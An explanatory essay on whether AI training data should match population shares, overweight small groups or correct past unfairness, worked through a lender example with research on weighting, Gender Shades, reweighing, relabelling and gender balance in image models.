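ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, has published 18 data-quality metrics with formulas. Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* says one set checks whether data treat different groups evenly. If "evenly" means similar numbers from each group, the lender's proportional dataset would score poorly on that set. More specific European standards on dataset quality and on bias were still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025.

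### Which population, and who decides

The lender's target of 30% describes its applicants at one time and in one market. If the lender opens branches in a new region and expects B's share to rise to 40%, the weights become 0.67 and 4, and the effective sample size falls to 500. An advantage of weighting is that the lender can make this change without collecting new records, but the weights now depend on a business forecast.

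When a system serves several countries, it isn't obvious which population its data should match. Suppose 90% of applicants live in a country where B makes up 30% of applicants, and the rest live in one where B makes up 80%. B then makes up 35% of all applicants, and a dataset with that share matches neither country. Article 10's reference to the geographical setting seems to count against relying on the pooled figure, at least for testing.

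Even within one country, the lender must decide whether its population is the people who apply, the people who could apply, or everyone who lives there. If many people from B don't apply because they expect a refusal, data that match the applicants will underrepresent B. The advice to match the population doesn't help the lender choose between these populations.

Chasalow and Levy argue that the choice depends on values as well as facts, and their historical examples support them. In the 1920s, Robert and Helen Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for a study of American life. They wanted a city "as representative as possible", but also one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and they left Black residents out of their results. Their book became a bestseller, and many readers took it as a portrait of the whole country. Early Gallup polls included too few women, immigrants, African Americans and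 poor people, partly because these people did not fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter.

Old data may also no longer match the population. In the 1880s American life insurers charged Black customers the standard price for two thirds of the standard benefit. They cited the 1870 census and other data to show that Black people died younger, and claimed that this would always be so. Activists replied that figures from so soon after slavery could not represent the future of free people. A lender that trains a model on ten-year-old loans makes a milder assumption of the same kind, that the patterns in those loans still hold.

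These examples also weaken the argument from legitimacy. From the 1860s the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer farmers, chosen for their judgement, to estimate crops in their area. It later switched to random sampling because the volunteers' reports were inaccurate. The new samples matched the farming population better, but the department lost its long relationships with the farmers, and the data served government planning more than the farmers. People from B likewise gain no say over a lender's credit policy by supplying 30% of its records. Some people would rather not supply any. A 2019 workshop on the harms of data collection was titled "Please Don't Include Us". The case for proportional data rests mostly on accuracy, and legitimacy adds little to it unless the people in the data also have some control over its use.

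### Small groups in proportional data

The accuracy argument has its own weakness, which is that a small group has little effect on average accuracy. Suppose 1% of the lender's applicants belong to a third group, C, and 20% of C would repay. A proportional dataset of 1,000 records contains about 10 people from C, two of whom repaid. A model that is wrong about every member of C loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy.

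How well the lender can learn about a group depends on how many records it has from that group, not on their share of the file. With 10 records from C, its estimate of the group's repayment rate has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. To get 100 good borrowers from C while matching the population's proportions, the lender would need 50,000 records in total.

Because of this problem, researchers use the same terms in different senses. Chasalow and Levy note that "representation bias" can mean that a sample is out of proportion, or that a small group gets a worse model even though the sample is in proportion. They also cite Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who study bias in face recognition and use "user-representative" for datasets with equal numbers from each subgroup, a definition that the lender's proportional dataset doesn't meet.

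Defenders of proportional data can reasonably reply that the lender could collect records in one proportion and weight them to another, as Neyman's theory of sampling allows. It could sample 500 people from each of its two main groups, then weight each person in A by 1.4 and each person in B by 0.6. The weighted data would match the population, with an effective sample size of about 862, and the lender would have 500 people from B to learn from, compared with 300 in a proportional sample.

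Collecting extra records from B and then weighting them back to B's share of the population removes most of the difficulty of testing a model, provided the lender can find the people. It helps less with training. Once the lender applies the weights, B's records again carry 30% of the weight in the total error that the algorithm minimises. If no single model suits both groups, the trained model will still tend to fit A better, however many records from B the lender has collected. To change that, the lender would have to count a mistake about someone from B more heavily than a mistake about someone from A.

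## The case for giving small groups a larger share

Some researchers would give small groups a larger share of the training data than they have in the population. Their main argument is that adding records brings diminishing returns. A model usually makes fewer mistakes about a group as it learns from more of the group's records, but each new record helps less than the one before. Data that match the population contain few records from a small group, so adding one more helps more than adding one from a large group.

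A developer who only wants the fewest mistakes overall can accept this argument. Someone who also thinks that applicants from B should not face more wrongful refusals just because their group is small has a reason to go further, even if applicants from A fare somewhat worse as a result.

### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

The best-known example of a model that fails an underrepresented group is in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo of their face. Buolamwini and Gebru needed a new test set because existing ones contained few people with darker skin. In IJB-A, a US government collection of 500 public figures, 4.4% were women with darker skin and 59.4% were men with lighter skin.

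The researchers collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and for the contrast in typical skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. The dataset was only roughly balanced, since women with darker skin made up 21% of it and men with lighter skin made up 30%.

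| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with darker skin | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Men with darker skin | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Women with lighter skin | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Men with lighter skin | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A test set with the same mix of people as IJB-A would have hidden much of the problem. If IBM's error rates within each group stayed the same, its overall error on that mix would be about 5% instead of 12%.

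None of the companies had disclosed its training data, so the audit could not show that a shortage of women with darker skin in training had caused the errors. All three programs did worst on women with darker skin even in the South African photos, which were good and included both skin types, though the European parliaments' photos tended to be sharper and this might have affected the overall results. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may be only part of the explanation, because it may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

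In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for women with darker skin and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of women with darker skin.

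The gaps were evidently not a hard limit of the technology, and they could be narrowed without making the model worse overall. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) say in *Representation Matters* that companies responded to the first audit by collecting more data on the groups concerned. The added data plausibly explains the improvement, but the companies could also have changed other parts of their programs, so it is hard to know how much the data contributed.

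### How error depends on a group's records

Rolf and colleagues turned the argument about diminishing returns into a formula. They assume that a model's average error on a group g is roughly

error on g = σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the total number. The first term is error that only records from the group can reduce, and the second is error that anyone's records can reduce. The last term, δ_g, is error that remains however much data the developer collects. The constants σ_g and τ_g set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how fast those terms shrink as records are added.

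Suppose income has the same effect on some outcome in both groups, but the groups start from different levels. Records from both groups help a model estimate the effect of income, but only records from B help it estimate B's starting level. Rolf and colleagues show that for a simple linear model of this kind, the squared error on B includes a term proportional to 1/n_B, so p equals 1. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, the second term disappears. The first term disappears if group makes no difference to the outcome and the model reflects this, in which case any mix of groups is as good as any other.

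### The share that minimises average error

Average error weights each group's error by its share of the population, γ_g. If the total number of records is fixed, only the first term depends on the mix, so the task is to minimise the sum of γ_g σ_g² / n_g^p over the groups. At the best mix, one more record must reduce the average error by the same amount whichever group it comes from. (If it did not, the developer could gain by swapping a record from one group for a record from another.) The benefit of one more record is proportional to γ_g σ_g² / n_g^(p+1). Setting this equal across groups gives the result:

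best share of g is proportional to (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

If the lender's two groups have equal constants and p is 1, the exponent is one half, so the shares are proportional to the square roots of 0.7 and 0.3, about 0.837 and 0.548. Group B should then supply 0.548 / (0.837 + 0.548), or about 40% of the records, which is between its 30% share of the population and an equal split.

The table gives the first term of the formula for four datasets of 1,000 records, in thousandths of σ².

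| Records from B | Error term for A | Error term for B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the lender's file) | 1.11 | 10.00 | 3.78 |
| 300 (population shares) | 1.43 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 400 (about the best share) | 1.67 | 2.50 | 1.92 |
| 500 (equal groups) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Moving from the lender's file to any of the other datasets roughly halves the average, but the choice among those datasets hardly affects it. Raising B's share from 30% to 40% lowers the average by only 4%, and under these assumptions equal groups give exactly the same average as population shares. The mix does change how the error is divided between the groups. Compared with population shares, equal groups lower the term for B by 40% and raise the term for A by 40%. So for a lender that already has proportional data, the argument from average accuracy is correct but weak, and the case for giving B a larger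 share depends mostly on how much the lender cares about errors in B.

The 40% also depends on the assumed values of p and the constants. If p is 0.2 instead of 1, B's best share is 33%. A smaller p moves the best shares towards the population shares, and a larger p moves them towards equal groups. Repayment varies less in B than in A, so if the lender only wanted to estimate each group's repayment rate, B's best share would be about 34%. If σ² for B were less than about 43% of σ² for A, B's best share would be below its share of the population.

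Rolf and colleagues prove that when there are more than two groups and the constants are equal, every group of below-average size should get at least its population share. In a population split 68%, 30%, 1% and 1%, with p equal to 1, the best shares are about 52%, 35%, 6% and 6%, so the two smallest groups gain by far the most relative to their size.

### Five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets. For each one, they fixed the size of the training set, varied each group's share from 0 to 100 percent, and repeated the experiment with ten random draws. They chose the population share of animals in the picture data. For UCI Adult, they treated women as half of the population, although a third of the records are from women.

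| Data | Task | Groups (population share of the first) | Training records | Fitted p for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 pictures | Moves by air or by land | Animals, vehicles (10%) | 10,000 | 0.47, 0.54 |
| ISIC skin images | Malignant or benign | Aged 55 or over, under 55 (43%) | 4,092 | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Goodreads reviews | Rating from 1 to 5 | History, fantasy (38%) | 50,000 | 0.07, 0.02 |
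| Online courses | Earns a certificate | At most secondary education, more (16%) | 3,897 | 0.14, 0.07 |
| UCI Adult | Income over $50,000 | Women, men (50%) | 10,771 | 0.02, 0.21 |

The average error was nearly flat across the middle range of mixes in all five datasets, which is consistent with the lender's table. It rose sharply only near the extremes, for instance when animals made up less than 10% of the CIFAR-4 training pictures, or when older patients made up less than 20% of the skin images. Each group's error could still change considerably over that middle range. A developer can therefore often reduce one group's error without raising the average much, though the other group's error may rise.

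Eight of the ten fitted exponents are 0.21 or less. With exponents that low, the formula would put B's best share only slightly above 30%. The exponents also differ between groups, so the simple formula does not hold and the best mix can depend on the size of the dataset. Some of the fitted constants were very uncertain, and Rolf and colleagues warn against treating them as exact.

They also compared changing the data with changing how the model learns from it. Importance weighting, with the population shares as the target, made little difference on the course and income data and raised the error on the book reviews. On the two image datasets they also tried group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to reduce its error on whichever group has the highest error. It lowered group errors more than weighting did, and at some mixes it lowered the average error as well. Both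 methods helped most when a group was almost absent from the data and helped less when the mix was already good.

This suggests that having the right records is better than reweighting the wrong ones, but the comparison is slightly unfair to weighting. The weights were set to match population shares, so animals got only 10% of the total weight however many pictures of them the data contained. Giving small groups a larger share of the weight might have helped them more.

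More records can even make a model worse. The skin images came from several separate studies, and one of them, SONIC, contained only benign cases. It supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images in the full collection. On images from the other studies, the chance that the model ranked a malignant image above a benign one rose from 89.0% to 90.5% when the researchers left SONIC out of training. This contradicts the formula's assumption that extra records from any group never hurt.

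### Choosing a share from a pilot sample

A lender that does not know its constants could try to estimate them from a small sample before paying for a large one. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the book reviews:

1. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books.
2. They trained models on many subsets of the pilot sample and fitted the formula to the resulting errors.
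3. They used the formula to predict each genre's error in a new training set of between 5,000 and 40,000 reviews, and picked the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre.
4. They drew a new training set with that mix, trained a model on it and tested the model.

They ran the whole procedure ten times. On average, the chosen mixes gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than either population shares or equal shares, without raising the average error. But the recommended mix varied widely between runs. For a new training set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of history reviews ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. A lender with one pilot sample would get only one recommendation and could not tell where in the range it fell.

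In hindsight, the best share for history was between 1% and 7%, depending on the size of the new training set. History is the smaller genre in the population, at 38% of reviews, so protecting the worse-off genre meant giving the smaller one much less than its population share. Fantasy ratings were apparently harder to predict and required more training data. Giving more data to small groups is therefore the same as giving more data to groups with high error only when the model does worse on the small group.

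### Working with a fixed file

A team that cannot collect new records can still change how much the existing ones count. The lender could make B half of its training data by repeating or dropping records (resampling) or by weighting them. It could also go further and balance every cell (each combination of group and label). The last column of the table gives the effective sample size.

| Method | What the lender does | Records used | Effective sample size |
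|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat records | Uses each record from B nine times | 1,800 | 360 |
| Weight records | Counts each person from A as 0.56 and each from B as 5 | 1,000 | 360 |
| Drop records | Keeps 100 people from A, chosen at random | 200 | 200 |
| Weight cells | Gives each of the four cells a quarter of the weight | 1,000 | 239 |
| Drop records from cells | Keeps 20 people from each cell | 80 | 80 |

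As before, repeating records and weighting them usually have the same effect. If the lender repeats records, it should split off its test data first. Otherwise, copies of the same person's record may end up in both the training and test data, and the model will be tested on people it was trained on. Dropping records makes training faster, but it discards the records of 800 people from A and adds no information about B.

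Balancing the cells is the most drastic option. Only 20 people from B repaid, so weighting would make each count 22.5 times as much as anyone from A. The model would also learn from data in which half of group B repays, so its predicted probabilities would no longer fit the real group.

Every method in the table still relies on the same 100 people from B. A new dataset of 500 people from each group would put the same emphasis on B with an effective sample size of 1,000. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that some other combination of group shares and weights gives the same expected result with less random variation, unless the weights already suit how much the error varies in each group.

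Neural networks learn from small batches of records, so another way to repeat a small group's records is to draw more of each batch from that group. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, drew half of every batch from each group. They tested this on the COMPAS data with three training methods that penalise a demographic parity gap, here the difference between the groups' average predictions. With 2,500 training records and sex as the group, the gap on new data fell from 9.8 to 0.8 percentage points for one method, from 2.6 to 0.3 for another, and only from 13.6 to 12.6 for the third. With 250 records, the reductions were mostly smaller.

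The improvement probably occurs because the penalty is based on the gap in each batch. A random batch of 32 records from the lender's file would contain about three people from B, too few to measure a gap, whereas a balanced batch would contain 16. But a small gap doesn't guarantee good predictions, since a model that gave everyone the same score would have no gap.

Laakom and colleagues also derived a limit on how much unfairness can increase between the training data and new data. For demographic parity, the limit depends on 1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2), which for a fixed total is smallest when the groups are equal in size. For equal error rates, it depends on the smallest cell, which in the lender's file is the 20 people from B who repaid. Adding people from B who defaulted would not lower that limit. These results support collecting more records from small groups and small cells. They explain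 the gains from balanced batches less well, because drawing the same records more often does not add people to the data.

### When the group and the label are both rare

Balancing the groups can fail completely if the outcome of interest is rare. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial dataset of bank-account fraud that other researchers had generated from real applications. Of 900,000 training records, 1.1% were fraudulent and 4.3% came from customers aged 50 or over, but only 1,332 records met both conditions.

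The researchers trained standard models on four versions of the data. With the original mix, three of the four types of model flagged no fraud at all and were still 99% accurate. With equal numbers of older and younger customers, the same three again flagged nothing, because fraud still made up only 1.1% of the records. With equal numbers of fraudulent and honest records, all four types were usable and caught between 73% and 79% of fraud.

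Balancing all four cells as well left 5,328 of the 900,000 records, 1,332 from each cell, and added little to balancing the labels alone. The ratio of the rate at which the models flagged older customers to the rate for younger customers moved closer to 1 for two types of model and slightly further from 1 for the other two. It is also unclear that 1 is the right target. Fraud made up 3.5% of the older customers' records and 1.0% of the younger customers', so a model that made no mistakes would have a ratio of about 3.5.

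Yalcin and colleagues say that they tested on data with the original fraud rate of 1.1%, but report that about three quarters or more of the standard models' fraud warnings were correct. At that rate, a model that caught 76% of fraud and wrongly flagged 24% of honest customers would be right in only about 3% of its warnings. The reported figures fit a test set in which half of the records are fraudulent, so they need to be read with care.

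Because making the cells equal discards so much data, the researchers also searched for a compromise. Three settings controlled the balance of groups, the balance of labels and the difference between the groups' base rates. Each ran from 0, which keeps the original data, to 1, which makes the quantities equal. The researchers looked for the settings with the best combined score for fairness and accuracy. For logistic regression, the settings from the final search left the balance of labels unchanged and moved the groups about halfway to equality. For random forests, they balanced the labels fully and barely changed the groups. Because the best settings depended on the model, a team that switched models would have to search again.

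The smallest cell also limited this search. In one example, it held only 100 of the 22,000 records, so the researchers had to limit each sample to 394 records to compare mixes of the same size.

### When nobody has recorded the group

All of these methods require group labels, which many teams lack. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tried balancing the training data with predicted labels instead. They began with a program that predicted sex from photos. On a test set of mostly East Asian faces, it correctly classified 97.9% of men and 48.6% of women. They ran it on unlabelled pictures from FairFace, a collection with similar numbers of people from seven racial groups, and kept the highest-confidence predictions. They then selected equal numbers of pictures classified as men and as women, retrained the program on them, and repeated the process.

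With a strict confidence threshold, the program retrained with balancing was correct for 82.4% of men and 77.3% of women. Without balancing, the retrained program was correct for 97.4% of men and 54.1% of women. Balancing raised overall accuracy from 75.7% to 79.8%, but accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for men while rising by 23 for women. With a looser threshold, balancing lowered accuracy less for men and raised it less for women.

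The method backfired when the unlabelled pictures were badly skewed. In one test they all showed East Asian women, and balancing lowered overall accuracy from 81.3% to 71.6%. When half of the selected pictures must show men but none do, the method can only meet the rule by labelling women as men. A team therefore needs to know roughly what its unlabelled data contain. This was known for FairFace because its creators had already balanced it by race.

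The face program guesses the same attribute that defines the groups, but the lender's model predicts repayment. To copy this approach, the lender would need a second model to guess who belongs to B. If that model's guesses were 90% accurate, as in the earlier example, half of the people it counted as B would come from A. If the lender then repeated the records of everyone counted as B to give B a larger share, half of the extra weight would go to people from A.

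## The case for correcting past unfairness in the data

Changing a group's share of the data doesn't change its base rate, so a model trained on more records from B would still learn that one person in five from B repays. Some researchers think a model shouldn't learn this. If B repays less often because of generations of worse pay, then even a perfect sample of applicants records the result of that injustice. A model trained on it will refuse loans to the people the injustice has already harmed, and the refusals may help keep them poor. On this view, training data should describe outcomes as they would be without the unfairness.

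The argument is most persuasive when the label records somebody's decision. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine an employment bureau that wants to match candidates with jobs. It counts a past match as successful if the company hired the candidate, but companies favoured white men for board-level jobs. The bureau wants a model to learn only the companies' preferences that are unrelated to sex or race.

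### Two assumptions about what records show

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace much of the disagreement about fair algorithms to assumptions that people rarely state. They separate the qualities that a decision ought to depend on from the measurements that stand in for those qualities. A college may want students with perseverance, for example, but all it has is their answers to a survey about perseverance. In their definition, a fair procedure gives similar decisions to people who are similar in the underlying qualities. Nobody can observe those qualities directly, so nobody can check a procedure against this definition without assuming something about them. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions:

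- **"What you see is what you get"**: the records are faithful, so two people who look similar on paper really are similar.
- **"We're all equal"**: the groups have nearly the same spread of real qualities, so any large gap between them in the records comes from how the records arose.

A lender who makes the "what you see" assumption will accept that 50% of group A and 20% of group B repay, while one who makes the "all equal" assumption will consider the 30-point gap an artefact and want to remove it before training.

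The file cannot show which lender is right. It would contain the same 1,000 records whether 20% of B repaid, or 50% repaid and staff recorded three in five of those borrowers as defaulters. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) makes the same point about arrest records, since the true rate of reoffending usually cannot be measured.

Better records could show whether staff mislabelled anyone, but they would not end the dispute, because "we're all equal" can also be a moral claim. Someone may accept that the groups differ today and still think a decision-maker should treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues point out that the moral reading leads to the same mathematics as the factual one. In their college example, one admissions office wants the highest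 achievers at the time of application, another wants those with the greatest potential at birth, and a third wants to make up for class background. All three could look at the same exam scores and disagree about whether to adjust them.

The choice of assumption matters because each one calls for a different procedure. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the records are accurate, a lender can be fair by treating people with similar records similarly, and will be unfair if it forces the groups to have similar results. If the groups are equal but the records misrepresent them, the lender will discriminate if it trusts the records, and can prevent this by forcing similar results. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) likewise concludes that the supposed conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups comes from these differing assumptions.

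The truth may also lie between them, since distorted records can exaggerate a real difference. If 35% of group B would repay, a lender that trusts its file will underestimate the group's repayment rate by 15 percentage points, while one that gives both groups the file's overall rate of 47% will overestimate it by 12.

### Reweighing

Some methods change the training data to fit the assumption that the groups are equal. One of them, reweighing, counts records more or less until group and label are statistically independent. If they were independent already, the share of records with a given group and label would be the group's share multiplied by the label's share. Reweighing divides this expected share by the actual one:

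weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

B makes up 10% of the lender's file and good borrowers make up 47%, so the expected share of good borrowers from B is 4.7%. Their actual share is 2%, so their weight is 4.7 / 2, or 2.35.

| Records | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 450 | 42.3% | 45% | 0.94 | 423 |
| A, defaulted | 450 | 47.7% | 45% | 1.06 | 477 |
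| B, repaid | 20 | 4.7% | 2% | 2.35 | 47 |
| B, defaulted | 80 | 5.3% | 8% | 0.66 | 53 |

After reweighing, both groups have a base rate of 47%, but B is still 10% of the data, so the shortage of records from B remains. In one respect reweighing makes it worse, because 20 people in B are now counted as 47. B's effective sample size falls from 100 to about 69, while that of the whole file falls only to about 953.

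The 47% is the overall repayment rate in the file, not an estimate of how often people would repay in a fairer world. If the lender first weighted its groups to their population shares and then reweighed, both base rates would be 41%. Someone who thinks that B would repay as often as A does now, given the same opportunities, should want both rates to be 50%. The lender could achieve this by counting each good borrower from B 2.5 times and each bad one 0.625 times, and leaving A's weights unchanged.

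Kamiran and Calders keep the overall rate fixed because a bank can make only so many loans and a university has only so many places. Reweighing therefore makes A look slightly worse as well as making B look better, and a model trained on the result will tend to overestimate B's real chance of repaying.

### Relabelling near the boundary

The alternative is to change some of the labels. In the lender's file, the method that Kamiran and Calders call "massaging" would work like this:

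1. The lender trains a preliminary model to score everyone in the file by their chance of repaying.
2. It lists the defaulters from B, highest scores first, and the good borrowers from A, lowest scores first.
3. It calculates how many labels to change in each list by multiplying the gap in base rates by the sizes of the two groups and dividing by the size of the file. This gives 0.30 × 900 × 100 / 1,000, or 27.
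4. It relabels the first 27 people on B's list as having repaid and the first 27 on A's list as having defaulted.
5. It trains the final model on the changed file.

The new totals are 423 good borrowers in A and 47 in B, the same as the weighted totals under reweighing. Choosing people near the boundary, where the preliminary model's predictions are least certain, should reduce accuracy less than choosing at random. Kamiran and Calders also think discrimination is more likely to have affected borderline cases.

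But 27 is a third of B's defaulters, and they may not all be borderline. The online tutorial *Pre-processing Algorithms* gives an example with ten job applicants, where the formula gives 1.4 labels to change, which has to be rounded up to 2. One of the two noncitizens whose label changes from bad to good had an estimated chance of only 9% of a good label. The correction also reverses the gap between the groups, since the base rate of good labels is now 75% for noncitizens and 50% for citizens.

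If the original labels were right, relabelling is harder to defend than reweighing because it gives particular people false labels. Reweighing leaves every record unchanged and adjusts only how much each one counts in training. Another option, preferential sampling, repeats or drops records near the decision boundary until each combination of group and label has the size that reweighing would give it.

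### How well the methods work

Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on UCI Adult, with a high income as the desirable label. They changed only the training data and tested on unaltered records. A decision tree trained on the original data predicted a high income 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. Deleting the sex column left a gap of 16.7 points, because other columns, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife, also indicate sex. Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Preferential sampling and relabelling generally achieved a better trade-off than plain reweighing.

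The loss of accuracy may matter less than it appears. The researchers measured accuracy against the original labels, and Kamiran and Calders admit that insisting on this kind of accuracy is debatable if a biased process produced those labels.

Reweighing can leave a gap because it breaks only the direct link between group and label. Even if the model had the same error rates in both groups, it would approve a larger share of A, as in the earlier example, because real applicants from B would default at a higher rate.

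Other features can cause more serious failures. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) applied the reweighing formula to pictures of digits in which the colour of added noise strongly predicted the answer. They tested the models on pictures where colour and answer were unrelated. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. When the pictures also contained a cross whose position was linked to the answer, balancing only the colour gave a worst-group accuracy of 56%. Worst-group accuracy was zero when the colour depended on both the digit and the unwanted factor together, and a model could not separate the two. Similarly, a lender that reweighs by ethnicity may still get a model that treats B badly because of where its members live.

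Public fairness toolkits include both reweighing and relabelling. But Das, Uddin and colleagues examined 204 GitHub projects in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) and found that the most common mitigation methods were those that constrain the model during training.

### Should pictures of a profession show its real gender split?

An image generator doesn't grant or refuse anything to the people it depicts, so correcting its data raises fewer worries about unsuitable decisions. People still disagree about the target. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and found that some people want pictures of a profession to match labour statistics, while others want equal numbers of men and women regardless of the statistics.

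The argument for showing male and female engineers in their real proportions is that pictures shouldn't mislead people about the world. Supporters of an even split argue that someone who asks for "an engineer" hasn't asked for a man, and that a stream of male engineers helps to keep the profession male. Smith and colleagues cite studies that support both sides, in which pictures changed people's beliefs about the real make-up of groups. These studies suggest that stereotyped pictures do harm, but also that an even split could persuade people that half of all engineers are women. That belief might encourage girls to apply, or it might hide the fact that women are still underrepresented.

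Many image generators have met neither target. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open models, and used software to classify the sex of the people in them. Men appeared in 76.4% of the pictures. Their share did not fall steadily with newer versions. It was about 77% in the two oldest, 81% in the third and 70% in the newest. In the United States, 48% of scientists and 22% of programmers are women, but women appeared in only 1–18% of the pictures of scientists and 0–3% of those of programmers. The researchers checked only 50 of the software's classifications by hand and agreed with 48, so it may have made some mistakes, but errors on that scale could not explain gaps this large.

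Matching the actual workforce and reaching an even split would both require showing more women as programmers, so people who disagree about the ideal can still agree on that change. They would disagree about nurses, 87% of whom are women, because an even split would mean showing far more men than the profession has.

At least some image generators can match the real gender split in occupations. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) compared pictures from two generators with the Finnish workforce. Ideogram came close to the real shares of women in all five categories of occupation, from those with under 10% women to those with over 90%. DALL·E 3 showed women in 3% of its pictures of gender-balanced occupations and in 47% of its pictures of occupations where over 90% of workers are women. A generator that matches Finland's workforce will not match the workforce of every country where people use it.

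### Balancing image and text data

Training data explain much of this bias. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent sex and ethnicity of almost 200 million people in a widely used collection of captioned web images. The rates at which men and women appeared alongside particular terms predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in models trained on the collection. Models can also exaggerate imbalances in the data. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but about 10% of those the model generated. Training data with the desired split may therefore not produce that split in the output.

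In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested balancing by training more than 150 CLIP models, which score how well a caption fits a picture, on a billion image-text pairs each. Their method uses a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair to decide which pairs to keep. They aimed to keep about 90% of the data while balancing men and women overall and making sex independent of occupation. For occupations, this is close to the even-split target, although the researchers say the right target depends on the context.

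The researchers measured two kinds of bias. The first was a general preference for the word "man" over "woman" when a picture gave no reason for either. Balanced data reduced this preference, even when used only in the last tenth of training. The second was the association of occupations with one sex. This association weakened gradually as the model spent more time on balanced data, whether early or late in training, so the researchers recommend balancing the data from the start.

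In another experiment, they used a newer type of model, better-filtered data and 10 billion training examples. They showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the percentage-point difference between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where this difference was largest.

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
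|---|---|---|
| FairFace (faces) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (more realistic scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A difference of 38.8 points means that the model chose one sex about 69% of the time, and 29.9 points means about 65%. Balancing removed only between an eighth and just over a quarter of the largest association. One reason may be that a model can learn stereotypes indirectly. Even if half the pilots in the data are women, the model may still link cockpits with men, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers tried to break such indirect links by also balancing sex against a list of related words, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced the general preference for "man" but made it harder to weaken the links with occupations, probably because the method could not meet so many conditions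 at once.

Balancing removed many pictures of people, which on average made models better at classifying objects and worse at matching pictures with captions. With the better data and newer model, balancing no longer made matching worse, and the right caption was among the model's top five choices 87.1% of the time, up from 86.0%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is worthwhile but not enough by itself. CLIP models don't generate pictures, so the effect of balancing on an image generator could be larger or smaller.

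The same choice arises with text. A developer can add copies of sentences about nurses and engineers with "he" and "she" swapped, so that each profession is evenly split, or leave the sentences in their original proportions. Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on BERT, a language model, which they trained to predict whether readers would find a product review helpful. They altered common words in the reviews to create a misleading clue. Compared with balancing only the labels, balancing the clue as well raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%, but lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 66% to 57%. Because the task was narrow and the clue was artificial, this is weak evidence about general-purpose language models, which learn about professions from vast amounts of text that nobody has labelled by group.

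A training set can have only one mix of people, but users want pictures for different purposes. A careers brochure might reasonably show an even split, and a report on the labour market the real one. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) let users declare the split they want. Their method rewrites prompts to aim for that split, instead of altering the training data, and then checks the pictures against it.

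### Real differences and unsuitable loans

The main objection to correcting the lender's file is that the file may be right. Take 1,000 applicants, 700 from A and 300 from B, and a model that makes no mistakes. It approves the 350 people from A and the 60 from B who will repay. To approve 41% of each group without changing the number of loans, the lender must refuse 63 people from A who would have repaid and lend to 63 people from B who will default. Kamiran and Calders prove that no method can do better. If the overall approval rate stays fixed, a perfect model loses accuracy equal to twice the product of the two groups' shares, multiplied by the reduction in the gap between their approval rates. Here the gap falls from 30 percentage points to zero, so accuracy falls by 12.6 points.

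The 63 refusals are unfair to people from A. The correction may also harm some of the people from B it is meant to help, because the 63 defaults could leave them without savings or access to credit.

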